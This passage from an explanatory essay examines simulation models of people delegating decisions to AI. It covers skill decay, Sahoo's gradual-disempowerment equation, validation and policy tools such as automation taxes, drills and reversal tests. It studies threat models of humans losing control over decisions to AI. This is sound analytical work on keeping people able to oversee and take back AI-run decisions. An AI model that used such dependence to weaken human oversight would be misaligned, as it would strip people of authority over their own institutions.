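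Trying every combination soon becomes impractical. With ten values for each number, three numbers take 1,000 runs and ten numbers take ten billion. Latin hypercube sampling needs far fewer. The modeller divides each number's range into as many slices as there are runs, draws one value from each slice, and shuffles each number's values separately before combining them. The next table shows this for four runs, using the midpoint of each slice to keep the arithmetic simple. Delegation ranges from 10 to 50 per cent, the decay rate from 0.1 to 2.5 and the ceiling from 0.6 to 1.

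| Run | Delegation | Decay rate | Ceiling | Final skill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 15% | 1.6 | 0.75 | 0.58 |
| 2 | 25% | 0.4 | 0.65 | 0.57 |
| 3 | 35% | 2.2 | 0.95 | 0.43 |
| 4 | 45% | 1.0 | 0.85 | 0.47 |

Each slice of each range appears exactly once, and the claim fails in two of the four runs. The chance of failure is not necessarily 50 per cent, because the modeller chose the ranges and has no evidence that every value in them is equally likely.

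The method does not cover every combination. None of these runs pairs the highest delegation and decay rate with the lowest ceiling, which would leave skill at 0.23. A few hundred runs would come closer to such extremes and show which number matters most. The basic method also draws the numbers independently. If offices where skill fades quickly also tend to delegate more, the modeller has to build in that connection, or the runs will too rarely combine fast decay with high delegation.

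### Changing the structure

A conclusion can hold however the model's numbers are changed and still depend on a single rule. In *The rise and fall of cooperation through reputation and group polarization*, simulated people judge one another by rules such as "the enemy of an enemy is a friend". To isolate that rule's effect, the researchers added agents who followed only some of the rules, including a type that followed all but that one. A modeller of the claims office could similarly include some adjusters who lose skill but never copy colleagues, and others who copy colleagues but never lose skill.

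Modellers can also rebuild a model in another form and compare the results. *Cooperation, Defection, and the Commons* (2026) uses three logistic equations to reproduce Vasellini and colleagues' agent-based model of the ancient kingdom of Aksum, in which agents move across farmland, eat, reproduce and sometimes share food. With sharing, the population peaks at about 3,200 instead of 2,400, but it settles at about 2,100 either way. Results that appear in both forms probably don't depend on exactly who moves where. Two forms of a model may also give different results, as when averaging people's skills creates a lock-in that disappears once each person has their own skill level.

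It is particularly useful to add a process that could undo the result. Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, shows why. The paper imagines governments that rely on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI with broadly human-level abilities. Visible crises draw attention and money away from slower dangers, officials delegate more to keep up, and people lose the ability to challenge what the AI recommends. Human capacity $C$ changes from year to year according to

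$$C_{t+1} = C_t\,(1-\delta D_t-\alpha u_t),$$

where $D$ is the share of decisions delegated, $\delta$ is the erosion rate, and $\alpha$ is the further loss in years when capacity goes unused ($u$ = 1 in those years and 0 otherwise).

Sahoo varies $\delta$ and $\alpha$ across three scenarios and finds that the loss becomes irreversible after 40–50, 15–20 or 8–12 years. Sahoo concludes that the threshold is not an artefact of specific parameters. This is correct, but only because nothing in this equation can raise capacity, so capacity keeps falling at any positive erosion rate as long as some delegation continues.

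To test the conclusion, let people also relearn at a rate $g$ on the decisions they still make, which adds $g(1-D)(1-C)$ to capacity each year. Leave out the disuse term, and suppose that officials delegate whatever they lack the capacity to decide, so $D = 1-C$. The yearly change in capacity is then

$$g\,C(1-C)-\delta\,C(1-C) = (g-\delta)\,C(1-C).$$

Capacity now collapses if people relearn (at rate $g$) more slowly than they forget (at rate $\delta$), and recovers fully if they relearn faster. All three of Sahoo's scenarios in effect set $g$ to zero. Sahoo's reason for expecting little relearning is that rebuilding expertise would have to compete for money with highly optimised AI systems. This could well be right, but a modeller should then include that competition in the model and check whether it keeps $g$ below $\delta$.

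Sahoo also reports that capacity recovers under a full package of reforms, including protected budgets for prevention and decisions reserved for people. The published equation cannot produce a recovery, so that run must have used another rule. Another modeller would need to know this rule to repeat the run, and the ODD format is meant to prevent such gaps in a model's description.

### Whether weakened judgement comes first

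In Sahoo's account, delegating to AI weakens people's judgement. The opposing view is that judgement and institutions were already weak, which is why people delegate so readily and institutions fail to stop them. Both sides could accept that delegation and weak judgement reinforce each other, but they disagree about which comes first and about how strong institutions are when AI arrives.

Sahoo's historical evidence fits the opposing view at least as well. It shows inflation-adjusted American federal spending on prevention falling from $150 billion in 2007 to $92 billion in 2024, without recovering when the economy did. But the government had delegated little to AI for most of that time, so the data cannot show that delegation reduces capacity. Spending is also a loose measure of capacity. One of the figures must be mislabelled too, because Sahoo gives the $150 billion as about 86 per cent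 of all federal spending, but total federal spending in 2007 was about $2.7 trillion.

The evidence for the opposing view is also weak. In the international survey of adult skills, the share of American adults at the lowest levels of literacy rose from 19 per cent in 2017 to 28 per cent in 2023, a period mostly before AI chatbots became common. But reading ability is only one part of judgement, and the survey provides little information about institutions.

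How much the starting point matters depends on the model. With Sahoo's baseline rates, full delegation and unused capacity, capacity falls by 17 per cent a year, so starting at 70 per cent of full capacity means reaching the threshold only about two years sooner. In Huang and Vishnoi's model, a lower starting skill can change the final outcome by putting someone on the other side of the basin boundary.

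To distinguish between the two views, researchers would need to measure how well staff decide cases on their own, both before an office adopts AI and in similar offices without it. The invented figures below are the percentage of test cases that staff decide correctly on their own.

| | Two years before AI | When AI arrives | Two years after | Similar offices without AI, over the last two years |
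|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation weakens judgement | 72 | 72 | 64 | 72 to 72 |
| Judgement was already falling | 80 | 72 | 64 | 72 to 64 |

A study that began when the AI arrived and had no comparison offices would see a fall from 72 to 64 in both cases.

These figures show whether delegation weakens judgement, but not whether weak judgement leads people to delegate. To test that, an insurer could give extra training to staff at randomly chosen offices before the AI arrives. If they later delegate less than staff at other offices, weak judgement was one cause of delegation. If the insurer also chose at random which offices receive the AI first, one study could test both directions.

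### Comparing with data the modeller has not used

A model with enough adjustable numbers can reproduce almost any record, so it should be tested on data that weren't used to set them. A common method is to fit the model to the first part of a record and compare its output with the rest. Oreskes, Shrader-Frechette and Belitz (1994), in *Verification, validation, and confirmation of numerical models in the earth sciences*, observe that models often fail this test in practice, and that modellers then adjust the numbers until the second part fits too, which turns the test into more calibration. A modeller can avoid this by writing down the prediction in advance and reporting the first comparison, even if the fit is poor.

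The test should also use data that would differ under rival explanations. For the claims office, predicting the adjusters' error rate during an unannounced drill without the AI system is a better test than predicting another year of adoption figures, because fading skill and improving AI can produce the same adoption curve.

Copying is the main way AI use spreads in the population models, so it matters whether simulated people who copy behave like real ones. *Socio-Affective Agents as Models of Human Behaviour in the Networked Prisoner's Dilemma* (2017) compared two kinds of agent with human players. In studies with people, cooperation starts at 55–70 per cent, drops to less than 20–40 per cent after about twenty rounds and then stays there. Among agents that imitated one another, cooperation tended either to fall to zero or to rise above its starting level. In one set of runs, it fell from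 about 50 per cent to between 6 and 9 per cent within three rounds. Cooperation was more stable among the other agents, which responded to social and emotional cues, but it did not show the initial drop seen in people.

This shows that imitation can exaggerate how completely a group ends up at one extreme, the outcome that models of AI adoption predict. It does not refute those models, because the game and the copying rules differ. An office could check for imitation by recording whether adjusters who sit near heavy users take up the AI system sooner.

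### Trying to make the conclusion fail

Besides checking whether the conclusion holds under reasonable changes, the modeller can search for the smallest change that overturns it. In the single-user example with the original values, skill falls below 0.5 once delegation passes 43 per cent, or once the decay rate passes 2.3. A manager learns more from those two figures than from the statement that the result is "robust". It also helps to let someone who doubts the conclusion choose which values to try.

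Renaming the agents is another test. If a program gives identical results when its "AI agents" are renamed "farmers", the results may still be interesting, but connecting them with AI requires evidence or argument from outside the program.

*Do AI agents trump human agency?* (Monasterio Astobiza, 2025) has this problem. Its simulation ran for 157,097 iterations with four types of agent: cooperators, defectors, free riders and super-reciprocators, who amplify cooperation. It tracked twelve measures, including alignment, defined as how closely the agents' behaviour converged on common goals. Alignment stayed between 0.28 and 0.37. Agents reached strong consensus at low population density and split into competing groups at high density. Cooperation lasted only when resources exceeded a critical level.

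In an article about the study, *When artificial agents begin to outperform us*, Monasterio Astobiza describes the agents as "AI-like" and concludes that as such agents get better at aligning and optimising, "the space for distinctively human agency begins to shrink". The simulation does not test this, because none of its four agent types represents a person who could hand over a decision or take one back. The reported results concern cooperation and consensus among the agents. Alignment also varied so little that it cannot have risen much under any of the conditions. The large number of iterations makes the results more precise but does not change what the agents represent.

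The study is more careful than its title suggests. It warns readers not to mistake the agents' collective patterns for genuine intelligence, and the article calls the link to human society a "structural analogue". The article also cites research on AI systems that screen job applicants, which bears on human discretion more directly than the simulation does. The simulation's findings about density and resources can be accepted as findings about this artificial society. To address human agency, the simulation would need simulated people who choose whether to follow the artificial agents, a record of whose preference settles each decision, and runs in which the artificial agents are removed halfway through.

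Those simulated people would also need to be based on evidence. *Using player types to understand cooperative behaviour under economic and sociocultural heterogeneity* shows one way to do this. The researchers had people play a fishing game in a laboratory and calculated the shares of free-riders, conditional cooperators and neutral cooperators. They then simulated the same game with agents of each type in the same proportions, and added agents who chose at random as a baseline.

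### Whether anyone can verify such a model

Oreskes and colleagues argue that no number of successful tests can prove that a model of a natural system is true. Proof is possible only in a closed system, where every component is known, as in mathematics. Models of groundwater or climate are open, because their inputs are incomplete and their measurements rest on further assumptions. Offices are also open, because a new law or a popular manager can change how people use AI without appearing in the model's equations.

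A model that fits the data well can still reach wrong conclusions, because its errors can cancel out. Suppose 1 per cent of an office's decisions are wrong when they reach customers. One model assumes that the AI system is wrong 2 per cent of the time and that reviewers catch half the errors. Another assumes that the system is wrong 4 per cent of the time and that reviewers catch three-quarters of the errors. Both match the 1 per cent figure exactly, but if the office stopped reviewing, the first would predict 2 per cent wrong decisions and the second 4 per cent.

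Rykiel (1996) reports that some ecologists considered validation essential, some thought it impossible, and others thought modellers could only show that a model was invalid. The third position is enough for much practical work. Oreskes and colleagues themselves say that a model that fails to reproduce observations must be faulty somewhere, and that modellers can judge models relative to one another. In the example above, the results of a month without review in part of the office would be strong evidence against at least one of the two models.

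They also accept that successful tests make a model more likely to be right, especially if the tests are many and varied. Weather is an open system too, yet people reasonably trust tomorrow's forecast because forecasters have checked thousands of earlier ones. A model of irreversible dependence on AI has no such record. Modellers can test parts of it many times, such as how quickly skill fades or how often reviewers catch errors, but there may never be more than a few cases of the whole process.

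### Fifty years of *The Limits to Growth*

*The Limits to Growth* is one of the few policy simulations old enough to have a long track record. Its model, World3, produced several scenarios. In the standard run, industry and population grow until resource shortages cause a collapse in the twenty-first century.

Graham Turner, of the Australian research agency CSIRO, compared three of the scenarios with data from 1970 to 2000 in *A Comparison of The Limits to Growth with 30 Years of Reality* (2008). The data matched the standard run best. In *Update to Limits to Growth* (2021), Gaya Herrington compared newer data with four scenarios from a later version of the model, and two of them fitted better than the standard run. One starts with larger resources and collapses because of pollution, while the other assumes rapid technological progress and shows a milder decline. The scenario with the smallest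 declines fitted worst, but the differences were often not large.

This record is respectable, but it mostly covers growth, which all the scenarios show in those decades. Herrington notes that the scenarios diverge much more after 2020, so the earlier data could barely test whether a collapse would follow or what would cause it. Similarly, a model of the claims office could match ten years of rising AI use, but that would not show whether its prediction of lock-in was right. One serious attempt to return some of the work to people would test that prediction better.

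## What the results can say about governance

Suppose an insurance regulator reads about a simulated claims office that lost the ability to work without AI, and wants to make real offices practise settling claims by hand. The simulation supports such a rule only if four things are true, and each needs different evidence.

| Claim | Evidence it needs | What a simulation can supply alone |
|---|---|---|
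| Offices could become unable to go back | A mechanism that leads there, and signs that it operates in real offices | The mechanism |
| Offices are likely to end up there | Measured rates of skill loss and copying, and a record of how often offices got stuck | Very little |
| Compulsory practice would prevent it | A trial in which some offices practise and others don't | A prediction to test |
| Prevention is worth the cost | The costs, the harm avoided and a judgement about who should pay | The arithmetic, once someone supplies the values |

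Most policy experiments in these models address the third claim and take the second for granted. A regulator who can't estimate the chance of lock-in can still calculate how high it would have to be for a rule to be worth its cost. Suppose the rule costs an office £1 million over ten years, lock-in would cost it £20 million, and the rule prevents half of all cases. The rule then pays for itself if the chance of lock-in is above 10 per cent. If it prevents only one case in ten, the chance has to be above 50 per cent. People who disagree about the probability may still agree on whether it is above 10 per cent.

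### Rules for people who use AI

Huang and Vishnoi try three interventions in their single-user model. The adjuster in the earlier example has skill 0.4, uses an AI system with skill 0.5 and delegates 30 per cent of her claims. Without intervention, she ends up delegating all of them.

One intervention makes users reduce their reliance faster whenever they outperform the AI system, without making them increase it faster. If they cut back twice as fast, an expert with skill 0.7 who delegates 60 per cent of her claims keeps the skill she would otherwise lose. The adjuster with skill 0.4 gets no benefit, because she never outperforms the system and so never has a reason to cut back.

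Slowing every change in reliance has the opposite effect. At a sixth of the original speed, the adjuster has time to overtake the AI system and stops using it. But an expert with skill 0.7 who delegates 45 per cent cuts back too slowly and loses the skill she would have kept at the original speed. A regulator who wanted to help both would slow only increases in delegation.

The next intervention adds a perceived cost $\lambda$ to each delegated task, for example through extra paperwork. This makes the AI system seem less skilled than it is. The apparent skill $\hat\theta_a$ satisfies

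$$(1-\hat\theta_a)^2 = (1-\theta_a)^2+\lambda .$$

A cost of 0.11 lowers the system's apparent skill from 0.5 to 0.4, which is enough for the adjuster to keep her own skill. If the system's skill rises to 0.8, the regulator would have to raise the cost to 0.32 to keep its apparent skill at 0.4.

Huang and Vishnoi also consider a penalty for AI-generated work that an evaluator detects. Such a penalty suits a school better than an office that bought the AI system. In their formula, the penalty shrinks as AI skill rises and delegating becomes more tempting. A detection rate of one half adds 0.125 to the loss from delegating when AI skill is 0.5, but only 0.024 when it is 0.95.

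All these results depend on the assumption that people with enough practice outperform the AI system. A rule could instead preserve skill while people use AI, for example by making adjusters attempt each claim before they see the draft. In the population model of Frigerio and colleagues, two lasting outcomes are impossible once AI users retain a large enough share of full skill. If people keep the same way of working for about as long as skills take to adapt, the required share is 47 per cent by their formula when AI-assisted work loses a fair amount of value as more people produce it. The share rises to 77 per cent when AI output is more varied and loses less value this way. It is 97 per cent when there is no such loss, which is roughly the case in a claims office. Making adjusters attempt claims first would therefore narrow the conditions under which the office could get stuck, but would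 probably not remove them.

### Six instruments in the automation game

In the automation game, each firm automates too much because its rivals bear most of the lost sales. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas examine six ways to correct this. The table applies their formulas to the earlier example, in which five firms each automate 63 per cent of their tasks but would do best jointly at 35 per cent.

| Instrument | How it works | Each firm automates | Joint optimum |
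|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | Displaced workers recover 60 per cent of their pay instead of 30 | 66% | 50% |
| Universal basic income | Everyone receives the same payment, whether or not they lose their job | 63% | 35% |
| Tax on profits | Firms keep a smaller share of whatever they earn | 63% | 35% |
| Worker shareholding | Workers receive half of all profits and spend part of them in the sector | 61% | 35% |
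| Voluntary agreement | Three of the five firms agree to hold back | 49% for members, 63% for the others | 35% |
| Tax on automation | Firms pay 0.28 of a wage for each automated task | 35% | 35% |

A basic income and a tax on profits change how much money firms and workers have, but not what a firm gains by automating one more task. A basic income could make matters worse if higher sales attract new firms, because each firm would then bear a smaller share of the loss it causes. The voluntary agreement fails because each member earns more by breaking it.

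Retraining narrows the gap from 28 percentage points to 16 by making automation less harmful, which helps workers' incomes. But firms then automate slightly more, so retraining does not help keep decisions with people.

The tax works because it charges each firm for the part of the loss that falls on its rivals:

$$\tau = \ell\left(1-\frac1N\right).$$

Here $\ell$ is the sales lost per automated task and $N$ is the number of firms. The right tax rate is 28 per cent of a wage if workers spend half their income in the sector, but about 1 per cent if they spend a fiftieth, as insurance staff might. If displaced workers find better-paid jobs, the tax should become a subsidy. If AI produces 20 per cent more per task than a person, as in the earlier variation, the right rate rises to 44 per cent of a wage, because firms are also automating to take customers from one another. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas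 add that a tax in only one country could push automation abroad.

Of the six instruments compared, only a tax restores the joint optimum. A legal limit of 35 per cent would also restore it in this game, because the firms are identical. If the firms differed, the regulator would need to know each one's costs to set the right limits, but would not need to know them to set a tax.

A tax on automation is also a poor way to protect people's real authority over decisions. Of the two invented insurers described earlier, the one where adjusters sign an AI system's drafts without reading them would pay nothing, while the one where managers write and test the rules for a system that settles 90 per cent of claims would be taxed.

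### Minimum human participation and tests of reversal

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that policymakers consider regulating authority directly, by requiring a minimum human presence in decisive coalitions in areas such as democratic government, military operations and critical infrastructure. In the earlier example of a five-member committee, a rule that people must be able to win a vote without AI support would limit AI systems to two seats.

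This minimum guarantees people formal authority, but they have real authority only if they know what they are voting on. In Aghion and Tirole's model, a head of claims with an excellent drafting system investigated about 10 per cent of decisions. If three human members each do the same independently, only about 3 per cent of decisions will have at least two informed members. The minimum therefore works only if something else, such as planted errors, makes members investigate.

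Moon and Boudreaux also recommend a test of reversal. Such a test might require the claims office to show that it could reach 80 per cent of normal output, or 960 claims a week, within twelve weeks of losing its AI system. The office has 25 adjusters, needs 48 to handle that many claims and can add five every four weeks, so it would take twenty weeks and fail the test. To pass, it would have to keep 33 adjusters on the staff, at a cost of eight more salaries.

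Like any drill at a single office, this test does not measure the effect of a failure that hits several insurers at once. If five such insurers lose the same AI system together and compete for the same recruits, each gains only three adjusters in twelve weeks. An office that passed the test with 33 adjusters would then reach 60 per cent of its normal output.

Boudreaux told RAND that the team is developing "agency audits" to assess how each new AI model might affect human decision-making. An audit at launch is too early to measure dependency, because skills fade and staff leave afterwards. Auditors should repeat the audit on the organisation itself, even if the model stays the same.

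### Including the regulator in the model

The experiments so far hold the rule fixed while everyone else adapts. In reality, growing AI use causes harm, the harm leads to complaints, and complaints may lead to new rules. A modeller can add this response with a very small system dynamics model. Let $U$ be the amount of AI use that no rule restrains. It attracts further use at rate $a$, and the harm it causes produces new restraint at rate $b$, so

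$$\dot U = (a-b)\,U .$$

If $a$ is 0.2 a year, $b$ is 0.3 and unrestrained use starts at 10 percentage points of all work, total AI use rises by another 20 points and levels off. If $b$ is 0.1 instead, unrestrained use grows by about 10 per cent a year and does not stop by itself. The starting amount affects how far and how fast AI use grows, but whether it levels off depends only on which of $a$ and $b$ is larger.

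The response rate, $b$, is fragile because it is the product of several steps. Someone has to notice the harm, the public has to object, politicians have to take it up, parliament has to pass a law and an agency has to enforce it. Suppose $b$ would be 0.9 if nothing were lost on the way. If each of the five steps passes on 80 per cent, $b$ is 0.29 and AI use levels off, but if each passes on 70 per cent, $b$ is 0.15 and use does not level off. Delay also matters, because unrestrained use grows 2.7-fold if the first rules take five years to arrive. Compulsory reporting of failures could be enough to make AI use level off, even though it does not restrain use directly, because it could make the first step faster and more reliable.

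If AI companies spend part of their growing revenue on lobbying against regulation, $b$ falls as AI use rises, and a government response that would have been strong enough in the first year may be too weak in the fifth. The modeller has to choose these rates largely by judgement, so the model is better for finding the weak step in the response than for forecasting when a government will act.

### Where the models disagree

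Keeping staff in fixed manual and AI teams weakens collective lock-in but splits the workforce by skill. In an office of sixty adjusters, 40 per cent of whom use AI at any given time, the skill distribution of Frigerio and colleagues puts about thirty-one adjusters above a skill level of 0.8 and twenty-one below 0.3 if they rarely switch between working with and without AI. If they switch often, almost nobody is in either group. The divided workforce suits an office that needs experts for difficult claims, while the uniform one suits a chain of small branches where any adjuster may be alone on duty.

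The two population models also seem to give different results for tools that keep users practising. Frigerio and colleagues find that preserving skill during AI use can remove the trap. Lambiotte expects such tools to leave the thresholds for adopting and abandoning AI unchanged and only to lengthen the temporary advantage needed to lock a population in. The results differ because the tool in Frigerio and colleagues' model raises the level at which skill stops falling, while the tool in Lambiotte's slows the fall but still lets skill reach zero. An office can find out which model is closer to the truth by testing the unaided skill of people who have used AI for several years. If it has levelled off well above a beginner's, the tool deserves support. If it is still falling, Lambiotte's results favour spending the money on training for people who return to manual work, because faster relearning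 does raise the threshold for return.

A rule that AI systems must be very accurate can also conflict with keeping people capable. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* (Acemoglu, Kong and Ozdaglar, 2026) models decisions that need both general knowledge shared by a community and knowledge of the particular case. People build up the shared knowledge through their own efforts to learn, and AI agents that give good answers discourage those efforts. According to a summary by the MIT Stone Center, moderately accurate AI can bring a net benefit in the model, but very accurate agents do more harm than good. The model gives a reason to pay for learning separately, since people have less reason of their own to learn as the AI gets better. It doesn't justify a hospital buying a worse diagnostic system.

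### Choosing a rule without knowing which model is right

When models disagree and nobody knows how likely each is to be right, a regulator can look for a rule that works acceptably under all of them. The invented figures below show the net benefit of four rules to an insurance sector over ten years, in millions of pounds.

| Rule | Skill loss traps offices | Competition drives over-automation | AI is simply better and reliable | Largest regret |
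|---|---|---|---|---|
| No rule | −40 | 10 | 60 | 65 |
| Tax on automation | 0 | 35 | 20 | 40 |
| Drills and reserve staff | 20 | 15 | 50 | 20 |
| Ban on AI decisions | 25 | −10 | −30 | 90 |

Regret is the difference between a rule's result and the best result in the same column. If skill loss turns out to be the problem, a regulator who did nothing gets −40 when a ban would have given 25, so the regret is 65. Drills are not the best choice in any column, but their largest regret is smaller than that of any other rule. They are also the only rule that yields at least 10 in every column.

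Having no rule could still be right for someone confident enough in AI. Without the competition model, having no rule does better than drills when the chance of the skill trap is below one in seven.

The recommendation depends on which models are in the table. Suppose the regulator adds a case in which all the insurers' systems fail together, with results of −60 for no rule, 10 for the tax, −40 for drills and 20 for a ban. The largest regret for drills is now 60, and the tax becomes the safest choice because its largest regret is 40. Anyone who dislikes the recommended rule should therefore be allowed to propose a model in which it does badly, and the regulator should then decide whether that model is plausible enough to keep.

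A rule requiring drills would also produce information that no one could get under a ban. The drills would show within a year or two whether skill is fading, and so which column the sector is in. The regulator could then tighten the rule or drop it.

### When AI outperforms the best people

For a growing number of tasks, no amount of practice will make a person better than the AI system. The skill models predict full adoption for these tasks, so protecting people's skills no longer stops delegation.

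A regulator could still discourage people from delegating by imposing a penalty, but the penalty would have to exceed the AI system's whole advantage. In the earlier example, where adjusters reach a skill of at most 0.6 with practice and the AI system has a skill of 0.8, that advantage is 0.12. For as long as the rule lasted, customers would also get decisions that were worse by that amount on every claim an adjuster settled by hand. Few regulators should want this for ordinary claims. The remaining questions are who answers for the decisions, how people can challenge them and what happens if the system fails.

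**Accountability** means that an identifiable person or organisation has to explain a decision and bear the consequences if it is wrong. An adjuster who can't judge the AI system's work is a poor choice to hold accountable, because blaming her wouldn't change how the system decides. The insurer's managers, however, can choose the system, set its rules, test it and withdraw it. A simulation can compare holding the adjuster accountable with holding the managers accountable by giving each only the actions they could really take and checking whether errors fall.

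**Contestability** means that someone affected by a decision can have it re-examined by a person or body with the power to change it. Review can add errors when the reviewer is less accurate than the original decision-maker. Suppose the AI system gets 1 per cent of 1,000 claims wrong, and a human reviewer gets 10 per cent of the claims she examines wrong. If she reviews every claim and her judgement always prevails, she corrects nine of the ten errors but overturns 99 correct decisions.

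Appeals are different because claimants are more likely to appeal wrong decisions. Suppose four of the ten claimants with wrong decisions appeal, along with ten of the 990 with right ones. The reviewer then corrects between three and four errors and overturns one right decision. At her error rate, appeals improve the decisions as long as the AI system was wrong in more than a tenth of the cases that reach her. Claimants may also bring evidence the system never had, which would make her more accurate than she is on the original file. Even a second AI system could hear some appeals, provided it doesn't make the same mistakes as the first.

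Recovery from AI failures is the strongest remaining reason to preserve skill. For adjusters who can reach a skill of 0.6, the loss during a failure is 0.84 higher if they have lost all their skill than if they have kept in practice. Settling a tenth of claims by hand adds 0.012 to the average loss while the system works. If that is enough practice to keep their skill at 0.6, it is worthwhile when the system is unavailable for more than about five days a year. If failures are rarer, an independent second AI system may be a cheaper reserve, though it would not help if a court ordered the insurer to stop using AI.

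### Objections to drawing policy from these models

The most serious objection is that handing decisions to machines is often right. Collins (2026), in *A gradual disempowerment reading list*, points to research going back to the psychologist Paul Meehl's *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction* (1954), which shows that statistical prediction can outperform human judgement in some domains. Collins has argued for handing more decisions to AI for this reason. A rule that reserves decisions for humans also harms some people. If adjusters get 16 per cent of claims wrong and the AI system gets 4 per cent wrong, reserving 100 claims for adjusters leads to 12 more wrong decisions.

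This objection defeats any argument that treats rising delegation as harmful in itself. It has less force against concerns about dependency and authority, because studies of accuracy compare two ways of deciding a case today. They don't cover whether anyone could take the work back in ten years, or who chose the outcome that the formula predicts. Collins wants the benefits but fears that competition between companies and between states could push people out of decision-making completely. The practical answer is to count lost accuracy against any rule that restricts delegation, and to prefer rules that restrict it little, such as requirements to run drills.

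Another objection is that people change their behaviour when the rules change, so a model fitted to their old behaviour may poorly predict a new rule's effect. Robert Lucas raised this objection in 1976, and economists call it the Lucas critique. An office that must pass a drill every March may train its adjusters in February and neglect their training for the rest of the year. An office that must have people decide a fifth of its claims may give them the trivial ones. The simulated people in Lambiotte's model never look ahead, so they would not react to an announced rule until it had changed somebody's payoff.

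This is a good reason to distrust precise predictions about a rule. Modellers can address the problem by letting simulated managers search for the easiest way to comply, or by asking real managers to find loopholes in a role-playing exercise. Holding drills at random times would weaken the incentive to cram for them, and choosing claims at random would stop the office from picking easy ones. A pilot in some offices would then measure the new behaviour directly, although managers may behave better in a pilot than under a permanent rule.

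Early regulation has drawbacks. Rules written for this year's AI systems may fit next year's badly, and large firms can handle the paperwork more easily than new ones. Delaying deployment also withholds benefits. Suppose an office settles 1,200 claims a week, and a new system would cut its error rate from 16 to 4 per cent. If the office waits a year for the system, it will make about 7,500 more wrong decisions.

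Waiting can also make a tax ineffective when firms can't recover what they have spent on automation. In the automation game, a tax of 0.28 of a wage keeps automation at 35 per cent of tasks if firms expect it before they invest. If the tax arrives after they have automated 63 per cent of their tasks, it reverses none of that automation, because firms would then return a task to people only if the tax exceeded 0.63 of a wage. A regulator who isn't yet sure that a tax is needed could announce what evidence would trigger one and at what rate, so that firms consider the possibility before they invest.
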